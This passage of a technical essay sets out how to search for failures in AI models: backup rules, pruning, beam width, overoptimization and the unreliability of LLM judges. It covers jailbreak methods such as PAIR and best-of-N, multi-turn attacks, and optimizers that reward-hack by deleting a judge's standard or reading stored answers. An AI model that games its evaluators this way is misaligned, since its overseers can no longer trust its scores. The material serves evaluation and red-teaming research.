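A search that takes the maximum also favors branches where the evaluator is least reliable. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) saw this when they let Rainbow, a program trained to play Atari games, look ahead using an exact simulator and Rainbow's own estimates of how good later positions were. Looking ahead often made Rainbow play worse, sometimes no better than random, and the drop was largest when it looked only one step ahead.

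In one position from Breakout, a game of keeping a ball in the air with a paddle, the correct move was left, and Rainbow chose it without searching. During training it had nearly always moved left in such positions, so it had little experience of the positions that follow other moves. It overestimated their value, which led the search to move right. Across the game, Rainbow and its one-step search agreed on only 18% of moves.

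The analysis by Hallak and colleagues implies that the highest of n estimates, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, is too high by roughly

σ × ( √(2 × ln n) − ½ )

With 100 leaves, the overstatement is about 2.5 if σ is 1 and about 5 if σ is 2. A branch where σ is 2 therefore has an advantage of about 2.5 over a branch where σ is 1, even if its answers are no worse. In a tree with b children per node and d levels, ln n equals d × ln b, so the overstatement grows roughly with the square root of the depth.

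To fix this, they subtracted the extra bias from the noisier branches. They estimated the noise from how much Rainbow's estimate for a move changed after one step of lookahead, and tuned the size of the correction. Scores then rose with depth in every game they tested, and at four steps were typically more than double Rainbow's scores without search. In one game, Asteroids, the uncorrected search had worked just as well.

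A tester could make a similar correction by scoring some answers in each branch several times and measuring the spread, though this would miss systematic error. In Atari, a deeper search also relies less on the estimate at the end because it includes more points that the player has won along the way. Failure search lacks this advantage because the whole score usually comes from the judge.

### Maximum or mean

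Suppose the searcher tries ten opening questions, with ten continuations each, and the judge scores the 100 final answers. Every answer has a true severity of zero, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of one. Maximum backup gives the highest-scoring opening a score of about 2.5. Mean backup averages the ten scores for each opening, which reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.32, so the highest-scoring opening gets only about 0.5.

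But the mean also dilutes real failures. If one answer has a severity of 5, the average for its opening rises by just 0.5, which is about as much as the luckiest opening gains from error alone. The mean does better when a weakness is mild but widespread. The next table shows how often each rule picks the opening that differs from the other nine:

| What is different about the opening | Maximum picks it | Mean picks it |
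|---|---|---|
| One continuation has severity 5 | 99% | 54% |
| All ten continuations have severity 1 | 53% | 92% |

Extra depth makes the dilution worse. If the tree has another level, with ten children per node and still only one genuine failure, that failure raises its opening's average by 0.05. Choosing by the mean finds the right opening 20% of the time, and choosing by the maximum finds it 96% of the time. One more level lowers these figures to 13% and 88%. Both rules get worse because the tree has more answers but no more failures.

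Coulom measured how accurate each rule was on a small Go board, in points of the final score. The "mix" in this table is a rule that blends the mean with the value of the most-tested move:

| Simulated games | Error of mean | Error of maximum | Error of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.4 | 41.7 | 5.3 |
| 2,048 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| 16,384 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 262,144 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The maximum was by far the worst rule with few simulations and overtook the mean only with tens of thousands. The comparison probably favors the mix, because Coulom treated the mix's own estimate, from twice as many simulations, as the true value. The comparison measures how accurately each rule estimates a position's value, so it doesn't show which rule is best at finding rare failures.

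*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) proposes a compromise called the power mean. Each child i has an average score Xᵢ and has received a share wᵢ of the tests, and the parent's score is

( w₁ × X₁ᵖ + w₂ × X₂ᵖ + … )^(1/p)

The power mean equals the ordinary mean when p is 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. For three equally tested questions with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, it is 0.47 when p is 1, 0.56 when p is 2 and 0.81 when p is 10. Scores can't be negative.

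A tester looking for a single severe failure should back up the maximum score or a power mean with a high exponent, while one looking for a general weakness should back up the mean. The backed-up maximum is a poor estimate of severity, so testers should use it only to guide the search and not report it as a measure of severity.

### Scoring leaves more than once

In the example with 100 answers, averaging nine scores for each answer cuts the maximum's overstatement from 2.5 to about 0.84. The choice of backup rule then hardly matters, because both rules pick the right opening more than 99% of the time in both rows of the earlier table.

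That assumes the error is random. If half of the error variance comes from systematic error that differs between answers, nine scores reduce the overstatement only to about 1.87.

Scoring each of 100 answers nine times takes 900 scorings, most of them for answers that were never going to win. A tester can instead score every answer once and then score the top ten eight more times, which takes 180 scorings. The tester should discard the finalists' original scores, which are high partly by luck. If all the answers are in fact equally severe, the winner's average over its eight new scores is too high by about 0.54, a smaller error than with 900 scorings. An answer of severity 5 would almost certainly reach the top ten, but one of severity 1 often wouldn't, so this shortcut suits a search for severe failures.

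Rescoring is most useful before the searcher expands a node, since one lucky score can send many later tests into the wrong branch. Scoring the same reply again averages out the judge's errors, but the tester has to ask the target the same question again to see how often it fails.

### When depth is worth its cost

Some failures take several steps to appear, which is the strongest reason to search deeply. A chatbot may refuse a request at first and give in after five turns, and no number of one-turn tests will reveal that. The ring attack on KataGo also took many moves.

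Searching deeper also helps if later results are easier to judge. An agent's plan for fixing a program may be hard to assess, but once the agent has written the code, a test can show whether the program works. This is the single-agent version of Pearl's explanation of why deeper search helps in chess.

Tavčar's results support searching deeper when failures cluster. But artifacts cluster too, so it makes sense to check a question's reference answer before writing fifty variants of it.

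If none of this applies, a deep tree is mostly an inefficient way to collect more leaves, and the tester could write more independent questions instead.

### Comparing depths at equal cost

Theory can't settle which depth is best for a particular target and judge, but a fairly simple experiment can:

1. Choose several depths, including one, and give each the same budget. The budget should cover writing the tests, running the target and scoring the answers, because a ten-turn conversation costs more than a single question.
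2. Keep the target, searcher, judge and starting questions the same, and repeat each search several times.
3. Have people check the recorded failures, or a random sample from each depth, without telling them which depth produced them.
4. Compare the number of distinct genuine failures, and decide beforehand how large a drop will count as pathology.

Here is an invented result:

| Depth | Tests within budget | Recorded failures | Confirmed on checking | Genuine failures |
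|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 60% | 96 |
| 4 | 500 | 200 | 35% | 70 |

The recorded failures keep rising with depth, but the genuine ones peak at depth two. A tester who looked only at the recorded failures would choose depth four, which finds the fewest genuine failures of the three depths. Checking just 50 recorded failures from each depth is too few to be convincing, because the gap of 26 genuine failures between depths two and four then has a standard error of about 15. Checking every recorded failure removes that uncertainty, and repeating the searches shows how much the counts vary from run to run.

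No published study appears to have run this test on the failures of language models. ProbeLLM's recorded failure rate mostly rose with depth, but nobody checked the results separately at each level. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes close in one respect, since it tested language models on searching artificial trees using noisy scores while the researchers knew the true rewards. In binary trees six levels deep, Qwen3-8B did about as well as picking unexplored nodes at random. However, the experiment compared search strategies rather than depths, and the models were looking for rewards, not failures.

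*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) studied search depth outside language models. It varied the depth of a tree search while holding its budget constant, to see how well programs learned from it. Depth made little difference in most tasks, and a search two levels deep gave reasonable results even in Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. By contrast, the number of simulations had a strong effect in every task.

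## Choosing how widely to search and how hard to prune

A search can also lose a real failure because the evaluator scores it too low. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request for five turns and gives in on the sixth. If a judge scores the conversation after every turn, the early scores will be low, and a beam search that keeps only the highest-scoring conversations will probably drop this one before the sixth turn. Unlike an artifact, a dropped conversation never reaches the people who check the results.

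Repeated pruning compounds a small risk of losing a promising path. If such a path survives each pruning with probability 0.9, and the evaluator's errors are independent, it survives six prunings with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove that the chance of still being on a workable path is at most a similar product, with one factor per step.

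Repeating the whole search helps if the evaluator's errors are random. The chance that at least one run keeps a promising path through all six prunings rises to 78% with two runs and 90% with three. But if the evaluator underrates the same tenth of promising paths every time, the other 90% survive in every run, and more runs won't recover the rest.

### Search and repeated sampling in mathematics

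The best evidence on pruning losses comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare each final answer with a known one. A language model writes a solution step by step, and a verifier scores the unfinished solutions. The usual baseline is repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions independently, without pruning.

Yu and colleagues (2025) compared verifier-guided beam search with repeated sampling on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, with two kinds of verifier. A problem counted as solved if any of the finished solutions was right. With one solution per problem, search led by more than 20 percentage points in some settings. With 32 solutions, it trailed repeated sampling, by nearly 30 points in the worst case on MATH. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches failed because the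 search discarded a workable step that the model had written. The losses were larger on hard problems and on unfamiliar ones.

A toy calculation shows how the lead can change hands. Suppose search keeps the right path with probability 0.53, as above, and extra solutions don't help because they all descend from the same survivors. The chance that repeated sampling succeeds depends on how often a single sample is right:

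| Chance that one sample is right | Success with 32 samples | Samples needed to match search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 8 |
| 1% | 28% | 76 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 758 |

Search is far ahead at one sample in every row, but in the first row it has lost its lead by the eighth.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, set a harder task, because each method had to return a single answer. They tested one 7-billion-parameter model and its matching verifier on 23 sets of problems:

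| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of eight finished solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always continuing the highest-scoring unfinished solution | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search weren't significantly worse than best-of-eight, but they generated much more text for no gain. At least one of eight independent solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so the verifier also missed some correct answers in finished solutions.

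The verifier's scores were least reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is a problem for beam search, which can't return to a path it dropped early. It may also explain why Monte Carlo tree search did comparatively well, since the version Cinquin and colleagues used relies only on the scores of finished solutions.

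### When a better verifier keeps search ahead

Some searches do keep their lead, and whether they do depends largely on the verifier. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two verifiers using a small mathematics model. One estimates whether the latest step is correct, and the other whether the solution will end in the right answer. Both were trained on problems from the MATH training set, so science questions were outside their training data.

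| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% |
| 25 samples, with votes weighted by the verifier | 80.5% | 67.0% | 59.4% |
| Beam search, scoring each step's correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% |
| Beam search, scoring the likely outcome | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| Softer selection, using both scores | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% |

Beam search guided by step correctness did worse than a single sample on the science questions. A step that only restates the problem is correct, so it scores well without bringing the answer any closer. Scoring steps by their predicted outcome largely fixes this.

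The softer method in the last row proposes steps one at a time and accepts each with a probability that depends on both scores, so a low-scoring step sometimes survives. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote. Some of its advantage comes from the vote, since beam search with the same two scores averaged 53.6% without a vote and 60.8% with one.

Fadeeva and colleagues also increased the budget on 100 problems from each of three sets. Beam search stayed accurate on MATH as the beam grew, but its accuracy eventually fell on the science questions and on OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics set.

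Beam search had a clearer lead in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026). With 64 calls to the same verifier on MATH, it solved 51.8% of problems, while best-of-64 solved 42.4%. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions reached 44.6%, so this verifier was more useful for choosing steps than for choosing among finished answers, the opposite of what Cinquin and colleagues found. In *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a tree search guided by verifier rewards was still slightly ahead at 128 attempts per problem, finding a right answer for 82.6% of 902 problems, compared with 80.8% for independent sampling.

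Changing the search can also help. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), a standard tree search's accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 53.6% at the largest budget, about the same as best-of-32. A revised version kept improving and reached 58.4%. It uses sequential halving, which gives each option an equal number of trials, drops the weaker half, and repeats the process with the rest.

### Overoptimization of reward models

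In 2022, Gao and colleagues described the rise and fall of true quality under best-of-N with a simple curve:

d × (α − β × d), where d = √( ln N − (N − 1)/N )

Here d measures how far selection moves the chosen answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Best-of-N moves along it slowly, since d only doubles when the number of candidates rises from 32 to 60,000.

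Repeated pruning increases d much faster than a single round of best-of-N. The quantity under the square root adds up over successive selections, so picking one of 12 continuations six times gives a d of about 3.1. Best-of-N would need about 33,000 candidates to reach the same d, while the step-by-step search examines only 72. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to whole answers, so the peak may be at a different d for partial ones.

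### How wide to make the beam

A wider beam tolerates more scoring errors. A search with a beam of one loses a promising path as soon as one worse path outscores it, while a search with a beam of three loses it only if three worse paths outscore it at the same pruning step.

Suppose each pruning compares 12 paths, of which one is promising and the rest are equally poor. The evaluator's errors are independent and normal, with the same spread for every path. The chance that the promising path survives depends on how far its true score exceeds the others, measured in standard deviations of the error:

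| Paths kept | One pruning, gap of 1 | Six prunings, gap of 1 | One pruning, gap of 2 | Six prunings, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 31% | 0.1% | 64% | 7% |
| 3 of 12 | 60% | 5% | 88% | 47% |
| 6 of 12 | 83% | 32% | 97% | 83% |
| 9 of 12 | 95% | 71% | 99% | 97% |

Keeping nine of 12 has a precedent in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), whose search drops only the lowest-scoring quarter of unfinished solutions at each of four stages.

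However, if the number of paths generated per level is fixed, a wider beam means fewer continuations of each path. If the search generates 12 paths per level and keeps three, each survivor gets four continuations. If it keeps all 12, each gets one, and the procedure becomes best-of-12. The beam width therefore determines how much the search relies on the evaluator before the paths are complete.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates at each selection:

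1 + exp( Δ² / (2σ²) )

Δ is the true gap between the right path and the wrong ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The formula gives fewer than three candidates when Δ equals σ and about 91 when Δ is three times σ. With more candidates than that, the highest-scoring wrong path is expected to outscore the right one.

Independent errors of equal size weaken selection, but they can't make it worse than chance. With 16 candidates and a gap of one standard deviation between the right path and the others, the right path ranks first 26% of the time, while a random pick would find it 6% of the time.

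Yet Dalal and colleagues found that search sometimes lowered accuracy. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions, scoring candidates either by perplexity or with a trained verifier. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, and lower values counted as better. With a beam of four, perplexity scoring lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral and left Qwen unchanged, while the verifier raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses suggest systematic error in the perplexity scores, perhaps because fluent but wrong steps score well. The verifier's gains are relative to a single sample, though, and a beam of four involves 16 candidates per step, so the experiment doesn't show whether independent samples with the same compute would have gained as much.

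They advise trying a beam of two on a small set first and checking the margin between the two highest scores. In one subject with perplexity scoring, 44% of 2,770 selections had a margin below 0.1, so those choices were close to arbitrary. A tester can judge whether a margin is small by scoring the same path twice to see how much the score varies. A large margin can still lead to the wrong choice, because a judge with systematic error can be consistently wrong by a lot.

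Extra width also achieves little if the paths are nearly identical. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared continuations written from the same point in a solution and found that most pairs had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The paper's method prunes hard only where the candidates resemble each other. In the best case, it cut a Monte Carlo tree search on mathematics problems from 134,000 tokens to 14,000 with no loss of accuracy, though most savings were much smaller.

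Joo and Klabjan penalize keeping similar paths, because such paths probably share the evaluator's errors. On 500 MATH problems, with up to 64 solutions in parallel, the penalty raised Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2%, compared with 65.8% for best-of-64. With 16 solutions, the gain was only 0.6 points. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) instead estimates each score's uncertainty and samples from its plausible values, so a path with a low but uncertain score may still be kept. This search found correct solutions to more problems than the same search with ordinary scores.

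In the worst case, the beam must be impractically wide to keep the best answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a problem in which beam search discards every path to the best answer unless its width exceeds 2^(H/2 − 1), where H is the number of steps. For 40 steps, that is more than 500,000. This happens even though the scores contain no errors, because they measure how well a path turns out on average, and the best answer lies among paths that mostly turn out badly. Drawing more samples doesn't necessarily help. In an example from *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a beam search of width one that prunes by likelihood loses the best path at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

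### What carries over to failure search

Correct solutions and genuine failures may both be hard to find by chance, and pruning can discard either. But several differences limit how far the results from mathematics apply.

Correct answers are often not very rare, which suits repeated sampling. In the experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, a single sample was right nearly half the time. But if a chatbot fails on one question in a million, 32 independent questions will almost certainly reveal no failures, and even a search that loses half of the promising paths does better. The mathematical results therefore probably overstate the case against search when failures are very rare, though they are a fair warning when the target fails on 10% of questions.

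Extra samples also take more work to interpret in failure search, because the evaluator may mistake any extra acceptable answer for a failure, and someone then has to check it. Math benchmarks come with answers, so adding 1,000 wrong solutions to the pool does no harm when testing whether it contains a correct one.

A mathematics verifier can learn from many solutions with known outcomes, whereas a judge in failure search usually applies a written standard and may have had no training on conversations labelled by outcome. It's therefore easy to ask the judge the wrong question. If asked "Is this reply harmful?", it gives a chatbot that refuses for five turns a low score each time. "How likely is this conversation to end in a harmful reply?" is closer to the right question, though harder to answer. Pruning by KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances would have discarded the ring attack,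 because that estimate often fell sharply only at the last moment.

Pruning also requires a judge that can compare similar options. Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 questions with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the answer it scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have given. Much of the overall correlation arose because some questions get better answers than others from every model. A judge like this may be able to show that a model is weaker at long multiplication than at unit conversion, but still be poor at choosing which of four multiplication questions to keep.

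Asking the judge to compare answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, can help. When Landesberg asked which of two answers was better, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The 500 easy pairs among the 7,000 tested inflated this result, and the gain was less reliable when the judge chose among four answers.

### Reserving part of the budget

A tester can limit the failures lost to pruning by reserving some tests that don't depend on the evaluator's scores. Suppose the evaluator gives a whole region low scores early on, so the guided search never returns there. The region contains 10% of all questions, and the target fails on 5% of them. If the tester reserves 200 of 1,000 tests for questions chosen at random from the full set, there is a 63% chance that at least one exposes a failure in that region. With only 50 reserved tests the chance falls to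 22%, so a small reserve gives little protection.

The reserved tests should be independent, each written from scratch and run to the end. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) found that arranging attempts in a tree without guidance did worse than running them separately, because the branches split the budget among dead ends. Independent tests also provide an estimate of how often the target fails on ordinary questions. These tests won't reveal a failure if the judge passes the finished answer, so people need to read some of the answers it passed.

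### Repeated sampling as a control

To check whether the guidance helps, the tester can run a control with the same budget but no guidance. The same model writes the questions or conversations, but earlier results don't influence later tests. If the control finds as many distinct genuine failures as the guided search, the guidance has added nothing.

Many published comparisons are less demanding. The survey by Wei and colleagues reports that Monte Carlo tree search often improves results by 10% to 40% over greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer by always choosing the most likely next word. A tree search takes far more computation than writing one answer, so that figure can't show whether the tree was a good use of it. Wei and colleagues call for a standard way of reporting computation.

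The evaluator can account for most of the computation in a search. In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues, a plain majority vote over 25 samples generated about as much text as the softer search but used less than a sixth of the computation, because no verifier ran. With the computation the search used, the vote could have included roughly 160 samples. The difference is smaller in failure search, because the judge has to score the control's results too. But a search that judges a six-turn conversation after every turn still makes six judge calls, compared with one for the control.

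If the control does better, the tester can check whether pruning is to blame by continuing a random sample of discarded conversations to the end. If 100 discarded conversations produce six genuine failures and 100 that the search kept produce eight, the judge's early scores barely predict which conversations will fail, and the search should prune less or prune only at later turns. If the discarded conversations produce one failure and the kept ones produce 20, the pruning is working, and a wider beam would mostly waste tests.

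## Testing the judge on what the search selects

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. High accuracy on that set is weak evidence of accuracy on search results, because a search changes the mix of questions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 chatbot answers in a test set are about calendar dates. If the judge is wrong about 30% of the date answers and 2% of the others, it is right about 97% of the set. If a search then sends 90% of its tests to date questions, the same judge is right about only 73% of the results.

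Picking the best of several answers is also harder than scoring one. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 picked the best of four answers only 31.6% of the time, when a random choice would be right about a quarter of the time. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges did worse when they had to pick the one sound piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with a single flawed one. Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since each extra alternative is another chance to make a mistake.

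### Human labels for 6,642 outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how well judges recognise harmful outputs that attacks have drawn from a model. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and ran them on four target models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack methods, which rely on a judge to different degrees:

- Two methods don't consult a judge while they run.
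- PAIR revises its request using feedback from a judge, though the researchers class it with the methods that work without one.
- Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output that a judge rates most likely to be harmful.
- The fifth method uses the judge's verdicts to steer each step of its search.

A judge called StrongREJECT first scored every output, and people labelled only those it marked as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid a labelling service for the other 4,272. Labels ran from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. The scale measures willingness to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

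Four other judges then classified the outputs. The researchers kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each combination of model and attack. This left 2,746 outputs, on which guessing would score 50%. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. On outputs from unmodified requests, HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

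Moving the cutoff for a harmful verdict wouldn't have helped. JailJudge, one of the judges, gives graded scores, so the researchers could calculate how often it scored a harmful output above a harmless one. For Llama's outputs, it did so between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

### What the filter does to the result

These figures exclude the obvious refusals that StrongREJECT filtered out, so a judge could be near chance on the remaining outputs and still be accurate overall. Most attacks fail, and the target often responds with an obvious refusal. Suppose a judge sees 10,000 outputs and correctly classifies all 9,000 plain refusals, but only 55% of the 1,000 outputs that look harmful enough to pass the filter. Its overall accuracy is then 95.5%. A developer's test set might show that figure, but someone running a search needs the 55% figure because the search discards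 the refusals.

The four judges rated outputs that StrongREJECT had already selected, so StrongREJECT's precision is the share of labelled outputs that people found harmful. The paper's figures for this share contradict each other. It reports 1,437 outputs (78%) as harmful and 5,205 (22%) as harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also states that labels become rarer from 1 to 5, although it calls the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither version. The share of StrongREJECT's recorded failures that were artifacts is nearly four in five if the counts are right, or about one in five if the percentages are.

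Adding a second judge that performs near chance helps little. Suppose 22% of the selected outputs are harmful, and a second judge flags 55% of the harmful ones and 45% of the harmless ones. Keeping only the outputs that both judges flagged raises precision from 22% to about 26%.

Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT judged harmless, so the study can't show how many harmful outputs it missed. The four judges are specialised classifiers from around 2024, and stronger general-purpose models might do better.

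### Why the ranking of attacks reversed

Studies of attacks usually count a request as a success if the judge flags at least one output. That favours methods that make many attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. In the comparison that *A Coin Flip for Safety* highlights, best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards.

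The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request. If 22% of flagged outputs are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one output to 71% with five and 92% with ten. But the judges' accuracy varied widely from request to request, so their errors probably cluster, and ten flagged outputs are no better than one for a request that the judge is consistently wrong about.

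Running the attacks for longer didn't consistently make the outputs easier to judge or, according to the human labels, more harmful. *PROBE* (2026) has a clearer case of a search drifting towards a judge's mistakes. It trained an auditor model to draw rule violations out of AI agents, with a judge supplying part of the reward. One rule required agents to get confirmation before changing data. The judge's flags for this rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a program that checked the agents' actions confirmed none of them. People also labelled 207 of the judge's verdicts on four rules. By these labels, the judge caught 90% of the real violations, but only 24% of its flags were correct.

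### When judges agree

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on several requests and still consistently wrong. One judge was right 59% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on outputs that three other judges had all misclassified. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have stayed near 59% on those outputs.

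A standard formula converts the overlap into an effective number of judges. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The reference was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of those errors may be defensible answers.

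Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with leading commercial ones on two sets of paired answers, one general and one about safety:

| Judges | Effective number, general | Majority right, general | Effective number, safety | Majority right, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
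| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| All 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general set, commercial judges from different providers still made correlated errors, about as correlated as those of the Gemini models with each other. Mixing commercial judges with the small models added more independent information, but the three strongest judges were still the most accurate on the general set. On the safety set, which is closer to failure search, no group did well, and with only 300 pairs the differences between groups could be due to chance.

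Judges can share an error because they make the same assumption. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models set up a physics problem in the same way and all answered 2,500 revolutions, but the reference answer was 3,536. Judges can also share an error because they rely on the same incomplete reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that they will all give low scores to correct answers the reference omits. Agreement among judges is therefore a poor reason to skip human review, though disagreement is a useful sign that a result needs it.

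### When the judge is related to the target

A judge that favours its own model's answers will make the search miss failures. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this bias using requirements that a program can check. It divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. On a coding test, the ratio was significantly above one for eight of 12 judges, and for GPT-5 it was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so it probably made few errors on other models' code, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. On an instruction-following test, the ratio was significantly above one for only two judges.

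Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may have nothing to do with who wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one. The study replaced that answer with another model's equally wrong answer to the same question and had the judge compare again. On a reading test, one Qwen model chose its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. In repeats of four earlier experiments, uncertainty about hard questions explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

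That finding isn't very reassuring for someone using a model to search for its own failures, because the search looks for questions the target can't answer reliably. If the target is also the judge, it will be judging answers to the questions on which Roytburg and colleagues found judges most uncertain. Using another company's model as the judge helps only if that model can answer the questions the target gets wrong.

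Other experiments disagree about how large the effect is:

- Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared how different judges rated the same model. Judges from the model's own family supported it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the others did. The order of the answers mattered more, since 55.4% of verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the two answers.
- *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced false claims in models' answers and found no sign that judges broadly miss them in their own model's work. The difference in detection was half a percentage point, with a 95% range from −2.7 to 1.7.

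Hiding the author's name is easy, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that it removed only about 8% of the bias in a medical test. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had models judge selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know the source, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. So style may account for much of the preference, and labels can add to it.

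The judge also has a limit that no instruction can overcome. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a system perceives two different inputs as the same, its reports about them can't reveal the difference when it sees them separately. It can learn of the blind spot only from something that can tell the inputs apart. A few lines of calendar code would be enough to detect the chatbot's leap-year mistake.

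### Errors outside the judge's verdict

A judge's opinion is only one part of the evaluator. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems in which one model rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. The work covered contracts, legal compliance and code quality. Wahi counts eleven kinds of evaluation failure, although the numbered entries come to 12, and sorts them into four classes:

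| Class | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | Leniency, misjudged severity, insistence on certain wording, scoring before reasoning | A judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors |
| Scoring software and metrics | Hidden default scores, crashes on unexpected formats, rigid matching rules | The optimizer deleted the judge's standard, the software gave everything a 3, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 |
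| Reference answers | Reversed labels, impossible test cases | The optimizer removed correct tax rules to match a wrong label |
| Reward hacking | Reading stored answers, copying favoured phrases, overfitting a small calibration set | Agents that could read stored answers scored 100%, compared with 68.1% when they couldn't |

The same software errors could corrupt a failure search. If the program records a failure whenever it can't read the judge's verdict, the search will favour questions that produce unreadable verdicts. Such verdicts can be common. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) excluded one judge because 211 of its 612 replies broke the required format. The tester should therefore record unreadable verdicts separately, and test the judge together with the software around it.

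Wahi also tried to improve a judge by rewriting its scoring standard. Four rounds of changes didn't raise its exact agreement with the reference scores. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before the score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is an increase from 23 matches to 28 out of 54 pieces of code, measured once. The same version of the judge had reached 80% agreement on the 15 pieces used to tune it, much higher than on the full 54.

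These observations come from one company's systems, using one family of models and mostly fewer than 20 test cases per task. A model also wrote the reference scores for 39 of the 54 pieces of code. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but not for estimating how common each failure is.

### Checking a sample from each stage

A tester can measure the judge on a search's own results as follows:

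1. Keep the judge, its instructions and the scoring software fixed. If any of them changes, test again.
2. Divide the results into early, middle and late stages of the search, and separate recorded failures from passes.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Hide the judge's verdict, the stage and the target's name, and have people label the results using the written definition of failure.
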